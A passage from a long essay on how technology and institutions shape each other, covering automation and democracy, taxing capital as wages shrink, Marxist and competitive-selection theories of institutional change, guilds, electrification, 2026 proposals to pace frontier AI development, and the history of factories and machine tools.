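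Acemoglu and Robinson also doubt that new ideas about fairness persuaded the elite to extend the vote. Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden became full democracies only after the First World War. Britain's 1867 reform is evidence against another explanation, that politicians were competing for new voters. The Conservative Benjamin Disraeli steered it through, but it enlarged the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns and only 45 per cent in the counties, where his party was strongest, and the Conservatives lost the next election.

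Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure the threat of revolution, and found strong support for it. However, a revolution next door can spread democratic ideas as well as fear. In a study of the 1832 reform, Aidt and Franck found that violence affected the 1831 election, but that members of Parliament voted on the bill in response to peaceful meetings, demonstrations and petitions.

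Inequality hinders democracy in Boix's account, because the rich have more to lose from elections, but in Acemoglu and Robinson's model it can bring democracy about, because the poor have more to gain from revolution. Both effects may be real, so if AI makes incomes less equal, what happens to democracy could depend on whether the poor still pose a threat. People without jobs cannot strike, but they can riot. Automating work would therefore not remove the threat unless governments also had police or machines that could control a crowd and would obey orders to do so.

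### Railways and mass armies

Before railways, an army of a million soldiers would soon have starved, because wagons could not bring enough food and the surrounding farmland could not feed so many. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) examined how transport and weapons affected the size of armies. Using data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, covering 443 cases of a country at war in a given year, they looked for changes after three dates.

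| Date | Event | Average change in army size | Change in share of population mobilised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1789 | French Revolution | No clear change | No clear change |
| 1859 | First major use of railways in war | +2.0 million | +2.1 percentage points |
| 1970 | Modern cruise missiles | −1.2 million | −2.0 percentage points |

These figures suggest that the mass army owed more to the railway than to the French Revolution and its idea of a "nation in arms", which many historians credit. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops. Once Onorato and colleagues accounted for track, most of the jump in army size after 1859 disappeared. The estimates change considerably without the two world wars. The evidence on missiles is weaker because the great powers fought few wars after 1970.

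Larger armies needed soldiers from every class. In 1868 Austria ended the legal ways for richer men to avoid military service, and Russia did the same in 1874 and France in 1905. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on automation and democracy, reports that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars. Governments found it easier to recruit people after giving them political rights.

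Democracy spread as mass armies shrank. According to Boix, the share of countries with democratic institutions rose from between 30 and 40 per cent in the mid-twentieth century to about 60 per cent in the early 2000s. If democracy still depended on mass armies, it should have weakened, so these armies may have helped to create democracies without being necessary to keep them going.

The link with taxes on the rich looks stronger. Scheve and Stasavage's *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, which covers twenty countries over two centuries, concludes that voters support such taxes most when the state has favoured the rich in some other way. In the world wars, governments conscripted workers but not capital, and factory owners profited from military orders. High taxes on the rich were a way to even out the sacrifice. Scheve told Stanford News, in *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations,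 changing beliefs*, that top income tax rates passed 70 per cent in countries that raised mass armies for the First World War. The countries in the worst financial trouble did not tax the rich the most, so the need for money cannot be the whole explanation.

Top tax rates later fell even as governments grew from 20 per cent of national output in 1950 to 43 per cent by the end of the century. The vote was evidently not enough to keep taxes on the rich high. If Scheve and Stasavage are right, a wide gap between AI owners and everyone else might not bring high taxes back. Voters would be more likely to demand them if they thought the government had helped the owners get rich, for example with subsidies.

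### How the explanations compare

Von Knebel reviews three explanations of why democracies arose and three of why they lasted, and asks how automation would affect each.

| Explanation | Historical evidence | Possible effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and equality make elections less threatening to the rich | Richer countries are more often democratic | More growth, but perhaps more inequality |
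| Rulers need soldiers and money for war | Suffrage laws cluster around major wars | Fewer soldiers needed, but still taxes |
| Employers need educated workers | Schooling and voting rights spread together | Fewer such workers needed |
| Democracies grow faster and innovate more | Income per head rises about 20 per cent after democratisation, but studies of innovation disagree | Unclear |
| Democracies win more wars | They choose their wars carefully and have loyal soldiers | Loyal soldiers matter less |
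| Democracies use information better | The Soviet Union could not process enough of it | AI may help dictators catch up |

Von Knebel concludes that the automation of labour and rising inequality are the greatest dangers, and that automated armies and cheaper repression add to them. But the review concentrates on reforms that rulers led or allowed, and leaves out influences such as democratic neighbours and a country's earlier experience of political competition. It may therefore overstate the importance of elites' calculations.

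Von Knebel also doubts that fear of revolution was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries where many people own guns are not more often democratic. That is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, since strikes and crowds can threaten a government without many guns. Automated policing could make revolts easier to suppress, but new weapons could make them harder to suppress. If autonomous drones become cheap enough for rebels, governments may again have reason to fear their citizens, although the drones would also endanger everyone else.

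### Does AI favour dictators?

AI could also affect democracy by changing how well governments process information. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that democracy succeeded in the twentieth century partly because the technology of the time could not process all of a country's information in one place. That limit put centralised dictatorships at a disadvantage and was also a weakness of Soviet planning. AI systems often learn better from more data, so centralising information could become an advantage, especially for a government that does not care about privacy.

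The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in 2022 that a dictator's AI would learn from distorted information. Suppose 40 per cent of people in a province oppose a new policy, but only 5 per cent dare to say so online. A system trained on posts from the province will greatly underestimate the opposition. If the police then punish the critics, the share who object online may fall to 2 per cent, and the policy will look more popular even as people grow angrier. Local officials who fear blame can distort the data further.

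Like a central planner, a government can check some of this against what people do. It could detect a food shortage from shop sales, but it couldn't learn from them what people would choose if they were free to. But a dictator may not need to know that. To break up a protest, the police need to know who is going and where, and they can learn this from phone records without understanding the protesters' reasons. AI could therefore help dictators stay in power more than it helps them govern well.

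### Taxes when wages shrink

Modern governments depend on wages for much of their revenue. In the United States, individual income tax raised about half of federal revenue in 2024, and payroll taxes raised about a third. In Germany, personal income tax and social contributions make up roughly two-thirds of tax revenue. In the United Kingdom, income tax and National Insurance supply about two-fifths of government receipts. Some income tax falls on pensions, dividends and interest, so the share from work is somewhat smaller.

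When wages are taxed more heavily than capital income, a fall in labour's share of income could reduce tax revenue even if national income stays the same. Suppose national income is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent, so it raises 18 + 6 = 24. If wages fall to 30 and capital income rises to 70, the same rates raise 9 + 10.5 = 19.5, almost a fifth less.

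| | Before | Wages halve | Wages halve and the state replaces lost take-home pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Capital income | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Revenue needed | 24 | 24 | 45 |
| Tax on wages at 30% | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Tax rate needed on capital income | 15% | 21% | 51% |

Paying for existing services would take only a moderate increase in the tax on capital, but replacing people's lost pay would be much more expensive. Growth would make it easier. If AI also doubled national income to 200 and all the gain went to capital, a rate of 21 per cent would cover the 45. Collecting the tax may be the hard part, because owners can move profits abroad and afford to lobby. According to Boix, the richest 0.01 per cent of US households gave 40 per cent of federal campaign contributions in 2012, compared with 10–15 per cent before the early 1990s.

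Taxes on labour can also speed up the loss of the wages they depend on. Suppose an employer pays a worker $50,000 plus a 20 per cent payroll tax, or $60,000 in total, and an AI system could do the same job for $55,000. Because of the tax, the AI system is cheaper than the worker, so the employer switches to it and the government loses both the payroll tax and the worker's income tax. This mattered little while AI could do few jobs, but as it becomes able to do more of them, payroll taxes increasingly reduce the revenue they are meant to raise.

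In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose replacing taxes on labour in stages. If AI displaces labour, governments could rely mainly on consumption taxes, such as value-added tax, which people pay when they spend, whether the money comes from wages, shares or a public payment. These taxes take a larger share of poor people's income, because they spend most of it, unless the government returns some of the revenue to them.

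AI systems might later use most of what they produce to build more AI, leaving human consumption a small part of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems themselves, which they compare to harvesting a resource that grows. Suppose AI systems worth $100 million grow by 20 per cent a year. A government that takes $20 million every year keeps them at the same size. If it waits ten years, they will be worth about $619 million and it can take about $124 million a year. When to start depends on how much people prefer money now to money later. The comparison leaves out the political risk that, after a delay, the owners will be powerful enough to refuse the tax.

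Other proposals would tax AI sooner. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a levy of perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue. Even if that revenue reached $1 trillion a year, the levy would raise $30 billion, compared with about $1.7 trillion from US payroll taxes. A tax on robots could raise more, but lawmakers would have to decide whether a warehouse arm, a spreadsheet or a chatbot counts as a robot. The tax would also discourage machines that make workers more productive, as well as those that replace them.

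Boix proposes using a robot tax to fund a "universal basic capital". Each person would receive a sum at birth and, as an adult, could spend the returns but not the sum itself. If AI makes capital more valuable, everyone would share in the gain. But citizens would still need political power to defend the laws protecting their capital, because a government that no longer needed their work could confiscate that capital as easily as it could cut their benefits.

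### Why votes might survive

People can matter politically without working. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians compete for their votes. Elections can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs, but it is less clear that elections would protect a whole population in that position. Pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and who would object if a government took away their parents' votes or pensions.

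Norway is often cited as a counterexample to the comparison with oil. Norwegian men had the vote by 1898 and women by 1913, and the country found its oil in 1969. Its government has since received a great deal of money that did not come from wages, but it has stayed democratic. The University of Washington's *Book by political scientist Victor Menaldo debunks notion of resource curse* (2016) describes Menaldo's related argument that the troubles of resource-rich countries come from institutions they formed before they found the resources. If this is right, democracies that already work well have less to fear from AI wealth than countries with weak institutions. However, most Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes on their wages, so Norway does not show that a democracy could survive without needing its people's work.

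Rights can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take back the vote, because it is hard to exclude people once they have organised political parties. But France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and fell to a coup in 1851. The right was only two years old when it was restricted, though, and had few established parties to defend it.

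Boix thinks democratic breakdown is unlikely in rich countries even with much more automation. Growth makes redistribution less painful for the rich, and voters can remove politicians who ignore their losses. He is more worried about poorer countries, which could lose factories to automated plants in rich ones and have fewer elections through which to respond. American factory employment fell from 19.5 million in 1979 to about 12 million in 2014. Trust in politicians also fell and populist parties grew, but he finds little evidence that rich democracies were breaking down. However, most people who lost factory jobs could still find other work, which would no longer be true in the scenario assumed for AI.

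So far AI has not made most workers unnecessary. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. That October, the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption to the American labour market as a whole. Both findings can be true because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. Both studies came out before the models of 2026, so we can't learn from them how much work those models will replace.

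## Why counter-productive institutions are replaced, and why many survive

If AI shrinks wages, governments will have good reason to tax something else, but tax law will change only if someone wants to change it, is able to, and finds it worth the trouble. Marx said little about how property relations that hold back production are replaced. G. A. Cohen made the best-known attempt to complete Marx's argument in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978).

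### Cohen's argument

Cohen argued from human nature that productive power tends to grow over long periods, because people face scarcity and are clever enough to improve their tools. Each level of productive power is compatible with only some kinds of property relations. Slavery could not be the general condition of workers in a society with computers, for example, because the education those workers would need would lead them to revolt successfully. Property relations last while they help productive power to grow. When they begin to hold it back, people replace them with the relations that best suit further growth.

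When a technology is incompatible with a form of property, the incompatibility alone does not show which will give way. If computers are incompatible with slavery, for example, a society could keep slavery and go without computers. Cohen's answer was that people seldom give up productive power once they have it, so the property relations have to change.

This is a functional explanation, which explains something by its effects. Levine and Wright (1980), in *Rationality and Class Struggle*, give the example of the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who explained magic rituals in the Trobriand Islands by how they calmed people before dangerous fishing trips. Such explanations can sound backwards, because an effect comes after its cause, but they work if some process preserves whatever has the useful effect. For example, we can say that arctic foxes have thick fur because it keeps them warm,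 since natural selection preserves useful traits. Cohen needed a similar process for property relations.

He also needed to say what counts as fettering. On one reading, property relations fetter production when output grows more slowly than it would under a feasible alternative. If output grows by 2 per cent a year under the existing system but would grow by 3 per cent under another, the alternative would produce only 10 per cent more after ten years, but about 2.7 times as much after a century. By this definition, the existing system fetters production throughout, even though output keeps growing.

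On the other reading, a system fetters productive power by using it wastefully. If a new machine doubles what people make in an hour, they could have the same goods for 20 hours' work a week instead of 40, or twice the goods for the same 40 hours. Cohen argued that capitalism is biased towards more goods, because companies profit from selling goods and not from leisure. Capitalism could therefore fetter productive power even while output grew as fast as possible.

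He later proposed to measure output by the standard of living, which could include leisure. Joshua Cohen, in *Minimalist Historical Materialism*, objects that this leaves the theory too vague to explain much. Suppose a reform raises the yearly income of ten landlords by $1,000 each and lowers that of 90 labourers by $100 each. Total income rises by $1,000, but most people are poorer. The theory gives no rule for weighing these gains against the losses, so it cannot determine whether the old system was a fetter.

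### Wanting change and being able to make it

Even a clear case of fettering would show only that some people had an interest in change. Levine and Wright argue that Cohen never showed how those people would get the capacity to bring it about, meaning organisation, ideas and material resources. Medieval peasants would probably have preferred to keep their whole harvest and live without lords, even if farming had then stopped improving, but they were too scattered to act on this. The lords wanted better farming largely to pay for wars against each other, so the growth of productive power depended on who ruled.

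Cohen argued that a class that could run production better attracts allies from other classes, while a class holding production back loses them. Levine and Wright replied that technology can also weaken the people who want change. Better transport and telecommunications let companies spread production over several countries, which makes it harder for workers to organise together, and better policing equipment makes uprisings more difficult.

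Fighting for change can also cost people more than they expect to gain from it. Suppose a reform would be worth $1,000 to each worker, joining the campaign costs $200, and one more person raises its chance of success by one in 100,000. A worker's expected gain from joining is one cent, so the worker does better to stay at home and hope that others succeed. Economists call this free riding. Levine and Wright note that people also join campaigns out of anger, solidarity or conviction, but a theory about productive power cannot predict when enough of them will feel that way.

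This criticism seriously weakens the claim that a counter-productive institution brings about its own removal. It does less to weaken the more modest claim, which Levine and Wright partly accept, that falling behind can make a government vulnerable. Revolutions often follow lost wars, because defeat weakens the state's power to suppress them, and states sometimes lose wars because their production has stagnated. Here, outsiders provide the capacity that people inside the country lack.

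### Competitive selection and the opening of Japan

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, gives rivalry as the main explanation. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he cited an old saying that technology merely opens a door, and added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Most groups can ignore a new technology for a while. But if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others must eventually copy that group or lose resources to it. This competitive selection could shape institutions as natural selection shapes traits such as fur.

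Selection can change a group's institutions without destroying the group. Governments imagine a defeat and reform to avoid it, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing aircraft. Fear of defeat can lead to reform even when the fear is mistaken.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, samurai were at the top of a feudal order and the country kept most foreigners out. The government brought gunsmiths together in one place and paid them not to make guns. Over two centuries of peace, Japanese weapons fell far behind European ones. Dafoe goes too far in saying that Japan lost the technology altogether, since many villages and lords kept old matchlocks.

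In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan with steamships that could move against the wind, and demanded that the country open itself to trade. He demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to use if they wanted him to stop firing. He said he would return the following year with more ships. Fifteen years of conflict followed, ending with the Meiji Restoration of 1868.

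The new government then replaced one institution after another. It abolished the feudal domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873, which ended the samurai's special military role. In 1876 it replaced their hereditary stipends with government bonds that were usually worth less. Former samurai rebelled in 1877 and lost to the conscript army. Japan went on to defeat Russia in the war of 1904–1905.

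For generations, no group inside Japan overthrew the old order, but it collapsed soon after a stronger outsider arrived. That is good evidence for Dafoe's view. Levine and Wright's point about capacity still matters, because China faced similar pressure earlier and responded differently. It lost a war to Britain in 1842 and another to Britain and France in 1860, but kept its old examinations for officials until 1905. Foreign pressure gave both countries a reason to change, but Japan's reformers already had the means to take power, because they included samurai from powerful domains with their own armies.

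Russia is an intermediate case. It abolished serfdom in 1861, after losing the Crimean War in 1856. Peasant unrest and moral objections also contributed, so the war may have affected the timing of abolition more than whether it happened.

### When rivalry is strong enough

Competitive selection works only where rivals can take something from those who fall behind. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested that Japan could neglect its weapons for so long because the sea protected it, and that on the Asian steppe it would have had to respond much sooner. Dafoe agrees that military rivalry has weakened in modern times, though warnings about national security can still push governments into reforms. Few countries have disappeared through conquest since 1945, so a government today can usually keep a bad tax system without risking the country's existence.

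Selection also takes time. In the growth example above, a rival would be only 10 per cent ahead after a decade, and luck or good harvests could hide the difference. Czechoslovakia kept central planning for years while its industry fell further behind Britain's.

Selection acts mainly on large units, such as countries and big companies, which survive or fail as a whole. A rich country can keep many bad institutions because its good ones make up for them. Dafoe observes that researchers who study individual decisions tend to find that choice and accident drive change, while those who study centuries tend to find that technology does. Both can be right. For example, rivalry may make every great power likely to build railways while leaving each free to decide who owns the trains.

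Rivalry also doesn't necessarily favour what is best for people. Dafoe mentions evidence that the median person's health and welfare declined after farming spread. Farming societies could still displace hunters and gatherers if they had more people and more stored food. Rivalry can spread harmful institutions that make a country stronger in war and eliminate ones that serve their purpose well but make it weaker. Joshua Cohen has a related worry that the Marxist theory does little to explain changes such as fairer incomes or wider political rights when they don't affect production.

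### Organised losers

Where outside pressure is weak, people who would lose from a change may be able to stop it. Suppose a new way of making furniture saves 1,000 customers $10 each and costs 20 craftsmen $300 each. The customers gain $10,000 in total and the craftsmen lose $6,000, so the customers could compensate the craftsmen fully and still be better off. The economic historian Mokyr, in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, explains why people rarely arrange this directly. Someone would have to identify the losers and measure their losses, and people would have a reason to exaggerate. Without compensation, the craftsmen are more likely to fight the change than the customers are to defend it, because each craftsman stands to lose $300 and each customer stands to gain only $10.

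The craftsmen cannot use the market to stop the change, because refusing to buy a product does not prevent anyone else from buying it. So they try to move the decision to a court, a parliament or a licensing body, where they can vote or argue against the change. Mokyr thinks these contests over who decides are as important as arguments about the technology.

Owners of machines resist new technology less often than one might expect, because they can buy the new machines. Lancashire mill owners who had used water power switched to steam. Workers cannot replace their skills as easily, especially late in life. If retraining costs $30,000 and raises pay by $2,000 a year, it makes sense for someone with 30 working years left but not for someone with ten.

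European craft guilds gave skilled workers a lasting way to protect themselves. Many began as ways to train apprentices, insure members and maintain a reputation for quality. Mokyr argues that they later held back new techniques by controlling prices, production methods and entry to the trade. Fixed prices stopped an inventor from underselling other members, and long apprenticeships taught newcomers the old methods.

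| Date | Place | What the guild or traders did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560s | Paris | Armourers stopped three coppersmiths from making an improved helmet | The king overruled the armourers |
| 1772 | Europe | Printers took legal action against a member's improved press | The member could not build it |
| 1855 | Vienna | Cabinetmakers sued Michael Thonet, who had invented a way to bend wood for furniture | The court gave his workshop a special privilege and dismissed the suit |
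| Late 19th century | Germany | Small shopkeepers campaigned against department stores | Major states put a special tax on large stores |

The historian S. R. Epstein defended the guilds because they passed on technical knowledge, and suggested that their secrecy protected inventors. Mokyr accepts the first point but doubts the second. The cases in the table show that guilds could block inventions, but not how often they did. Rulers intervened and decided the outcome in Paris and Vienna, so the guilds' power depended partly on government support.

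Rulers may have their own reasons to resist. Acemoglu and Robinson also argued in 2000 that people who fear losing political power are a greater obstacle than people who fear losing income. A king could tax a new industry's profits, but he could not easily regain his throne if the industry's owners and workers took it from him.

A simplified version of their reasoning also shows where foreign rivals come in. Let R be what power is worth to the rulers, p the chance that reform costs them their power, g their direct gain from reform, and d the chance that a foreign rival removes them if they refuse. They block reform when

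p × R > g + d × R.

Suppose power is worth 100 to rulers, and reform would bring them a direct gain of 10 but a 30 per cent chance of losing power. Rulers with no foreign enemies block reform, because the expected loss of 30 is greater than the gain of 10. If refusing reform brings a 25 per cent chance of conquest, the benefit of reform rises to 35 and they allow it. Very secure rulers may also allow reform, because it is very unlikely to end their power. Resistance is most likely from rulers who are safe from foreigners but insecure at home.

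### Why factories took decades to use electricity well

An old arrangement can survive even when nobody defends it. Thomas Edison's company opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920. The economic historian Paul David analysed the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

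A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, so owners built several storeys and placed machines according to how much power they needed. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Factories gained more when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. American manufacturing productivity rose quickly in the 1920s, when this arrangement spread.

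Waiting was often sensible. Suppose a new factory costs $100,000, interest is 6 per cent and the better layout saves $4,000 a year. Replacing a sound building costs $6,000 a year in interest alone, so the owner keeps it. When the old building wears out, the owner must pay for a new one anyway and chooses the better layout. The industry therefore takes decades to change, even though each owner's decision is reasonable.

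Companies may use AI in the same piecemeal way. If an insurer uses AI to assess a claim in a minute instead of an hour, but three managers still take ten days to approve it, the customer hardly notices. To gain more, the insurer would have to change who may approve claims and who is responsible for mistakes. Such changes could happen faster than electrification did, because software needs no new factory. But rapid progress in AI gives companies a reason to wait, since a redesigned procedure may soon be out of date.

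### Where AI will bring strong rivalry

The pressure to replace an institution depends on what happens to those who keep it. The judgements below are inferred from the cases above, not measured.

| Institution | Who could gain from its failure to adapt | Likely pressure to change |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers' rules on when to release a model | Rival developers | Strong |
| Military rules that require human approval | Hostile armies | Strong, but rarely tested |
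| A company's management structure | Competing companies | Strong where customers can easily leave |
| Cover letters in hiring | Competing employers | Weak if bad hiring costs employers little |
| Taxes on wages | Countries that compete for investment | Mixed, because rivalry also discourages taxes on capital |
| Courts and copyright law | Few direct rivals | Weak |
| Public consultations | Almost nobody | Very weak |

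Stock exchanges compete, but they kept continuous trading because they profited from selling speed. Competition therefore helps only if competitors gain by serving the institution's purpose better. Courts and consultations have almost no such competitors, so reform depends on voters and officials. Lawyers and doctors also influence who may practise, much as guild members did, and their skills would take years to replace.

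Strong rivalry can remove useful institutions too. Suppose one army requires an officer to approve every strike, while its enemy lets AI decide in a second. The rule may still serve its purpose of preventing wrongful killing, and so not be counter-productive in the sense used here, but an army that keeps losing battles will be tempted to drop it.

### Proposals to slow the race

AI developers have begun asking for relief from their rivalry. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, and they included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why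 developers did not just slow down on their own. An invented example with two developers illustrates the problem, using numbers for what the first developer gains.

| | The other accepts a limit | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| The first accepts a limit | 6 | 1 |
| The first races | 9 | 4 |

Each side gets 3 more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 4, although both would get 6 if they accepted a limit. A penalty of more than 3 for racing would solve this, but if outsiders detected only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be more than 6. An agreement therefore needs something that outsiders can measure.

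In November Pachocki proposed measuring models by their perplexity, which is based on how well they predict text after their first stage of training. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next pieces of text, so lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the plan, under which each developer would adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, and admitted that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

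On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also published his company's figures and offered to work on shared measures.

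He also warned that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that perplexity does not measure. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best downloadable reasoning models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that holds for the leading companies' private models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if developers put all their effort into the later stages of training.

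Developers outside the agreement could also catch up. If they were six months behind and kept their full speed while the members slowed to half, they would draw level after a year. They might take longer, because copying the leaders is easier than finding the way alone, and they would have less to copy as they closed the gap. Axios reports that American companies and politicians fear losing the lead to China for this reason. The Tokugawa government could not restrict guns abroad, but it could restrict them in Japan for two centuries because it controlled the whole country and no foreign power challenged it.

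If the main rivals accepted a limit and could verify that the others kept to it, selection between AI developers would weaken, and a company could spend longer on testing without losing its place. But weaker competition also has drawbacks. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A cap on capability would let smaller developers catch up, but requiring expensive safeguards could keep them out, as guild rules kept out new craftsmen.

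The proposals would do much less to slow competition between the companies and armies that use AI, because existing models are already good enough to change the way many of them work. Legislatures would have longer to adapt taxes and copyright before more capable models arrived, but they would still face organised opposition from the groups that stand to lose from the changes.

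## Institutions that shape technology

Guild rules and yearly farm contracts probably held back some machines, so institutions can affect technology as well as be affected by it. Tools also need funding before anyone can use them, and people tend to fund tools that suit the institutions they control.

This complicates the test for a counter-productive institution, which compares two institutions under the same technology. Suppose skilled workers can run a workshop themselves, or managers can plan every step for them. The invented figures show the workshop's output.

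| | Tools designed for skilled workers | Tools designed for managers |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers run the workshop | 130 | 100 |
| Managers plan every step | 110 | 120 |

If managers are the only people who can pay for research, inventors will develop only the tools in the right-hand column. Leaving the work to skilled workers will then look out of date, and it will be out of date as long as those are the only tools available. But the workshop could have produced 130 instead of 120 if someone had paid to develop the other tools. Competitive selection may not correct this, because it works only on tools that already exist.

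### Did machines create the factory?

Under the putting-out system in eighteenth-century England, many textile workers spun and wove at home with materials from a merchant, who collected the finished goods. Marglin (1974), in *What Do Bosses Do?*, argued that factories replaced this system because they gave owners control, not because they made better use of labour and materials. Some early factories used the same spinning jennies and handlooms that workers used at home. But the factory owner could decide how long and how hard people worked, and stop them from keeping some of the yarn.

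A way of organizing work can be profitable for the owner without being efficient. Suppose a weaver at home works 50 hours a week and makes 100 yards of cloth, or 2 yards an hour. In a factory, the same weaver has to work 70 hours and makes 126 yards, or 1.8 an hour. If weekly pay hardly rises, the owner earns more even though each hour of work produces less.

The historian David Landes replied in 1986 that putting-out was so cheap that factories could not compete until they had powered machines. He wrote that what made them succeed was "not the wish, but the muscle". The economist Paul Samuelson had already asked why, if bosses contributed nothing, workers did not hire the equipment themselves and undercut them. Part of the answer may be that many home workers owed money to one merchant and could not easily switch to another.

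*Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* (Berg 1988) finds both accounts too simple. The water frame, a spinning machine that Richard Arkwright patented in 1769, was at first small enough for a cottage and was turned by a handle. Arkwright's partnership licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, probably because people could have secretly copied it at home. Units of that size made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. When the patent was annulled in 1785, nobody thought of using the machine on a smaller scale. An observer that year would have concluded that the water frame needed a factory, although patent law was a large part of the reason it was used in one.

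Berg also doubts that the new machines were irresistible. Rioters attacked ten factories in 1779, and Arkwright's supporters collected 1,500 guns to defend his mill at Cromford. On the eve of the French Revolution, England had about 20,000 jennies and France fewer than 900. Berg attributes the difference to social conditions, though higher English wages would also have made labour-saving machines more worthwhile.

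Evidence from the United States a century later does not fully fit either Marglin's or Landes's account. *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2024) uses a government study from the 1890s that compared each step in making hundreds of products by hand and by factory methods. On average, a step took 17 per cent as long in the factory as by hand, so factories did far more than make people work longer. But powered machinery explained only a quarter to a third of the gain, and much of the rest came from dividing up the work. Nearly half of the factory steps used no power. Powered machinery also explained only 16 per cent of the shift to less skilled workers. The officials who ran the study deliberately compared advanced factories with old-fashioned workshops, so the usual gain was probably smaller.

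*The Coevolution of Technology and Organization* (Langlois, 1994) starts from the growing demand for cloth. Large, steady sales made expensive equipment worth buying, and owners of expensive equipment had more reason to supervise the people using it. Langlois cites research by Gregory Clark suggesting that workers accepted factory discipline because it brought them 60 per cent more pay. If so, control and productivity increased together. Factories could therefore have been efficient even though owners wanted control, and growing demand could have spread machines and factories at the same time even if the machines did not require factories.

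The same difficulty arises with remote work. *Away from Home and Back* compares remote work with the move from cottage to factory and finds that problems such as coordinating staff still hold it back. But a manager may order everyone back to the office either to gain control or because they cannot coordinate people at a distance, so the order alone doesn't show which reason applies.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

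In the 1940s American engineers began developing two ways to automate machine tools, which cut metal into parts. With record-playback, a machinist made the first part while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then replayed the tape to make more. With numerical control, someone, usually in an office, worked out the movements from a drawing and put them on tape as numbers.

Noble (2011) argued in *Forces of Production*, first published in 1984, that managers preferred numerical control partly because it took power away from machinists. General Electric lost a long strike in 1946 and was trying to regain control of the shop floor when its engineers demonstrated record-playback in 1947, with an accuracy of a thousandth of an inch. One engineer recalled that under record-playback, "the control of the machine remains with the machinist". The company did not promote record-playback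 after 1949, when it accepted a multi-million-dollar order for numerical control.

Noble also reports technical objections to record-playback, which copied any error in the original, added errors of its own, and could only repeat what a machinist could already do. The US Air Force, which paid for the development of numerical control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted more than that. *Automation After the Assembly Line* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) reports that the first numerically controlled tools made helicopter parts that needed more precision than even skilled machinists could readily achieve.

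In December 1984 The New York Review of Books printed an objection from B. Kuttner, who ran Computer Tool and Die Systems. Kuttner wrote that about 90 per cent of numerically controlled machines were in small workshops, which had no large workforce to subdue. The workshops bought them because they were good at making batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. An experienced machinist still planned and ran the work.

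James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied by citing a 1983 survey in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 per cent of the numerically controlled equipment, the same as their share of all machine tools. Kuttner's figure was probably much too high. Smaller plants had adopted numerical control roughly in proportion to the machines they owned, which suggests that it was useful for more than controlling workers. Their adoption does not explain the choice made in 1949, when the machines were far too expensive for a small workshop.

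Boustan and colleagues offer a comparison with Japan, where government-supported toolmakers developed cheaper, less precise machines for ordinary factories and dominated the market by the early 1970s. The source of the money evidently influenced the design. But the Japanese also used programs instead of recordings without having been through General Electric's strike, so numerical control probably had technical advantages.

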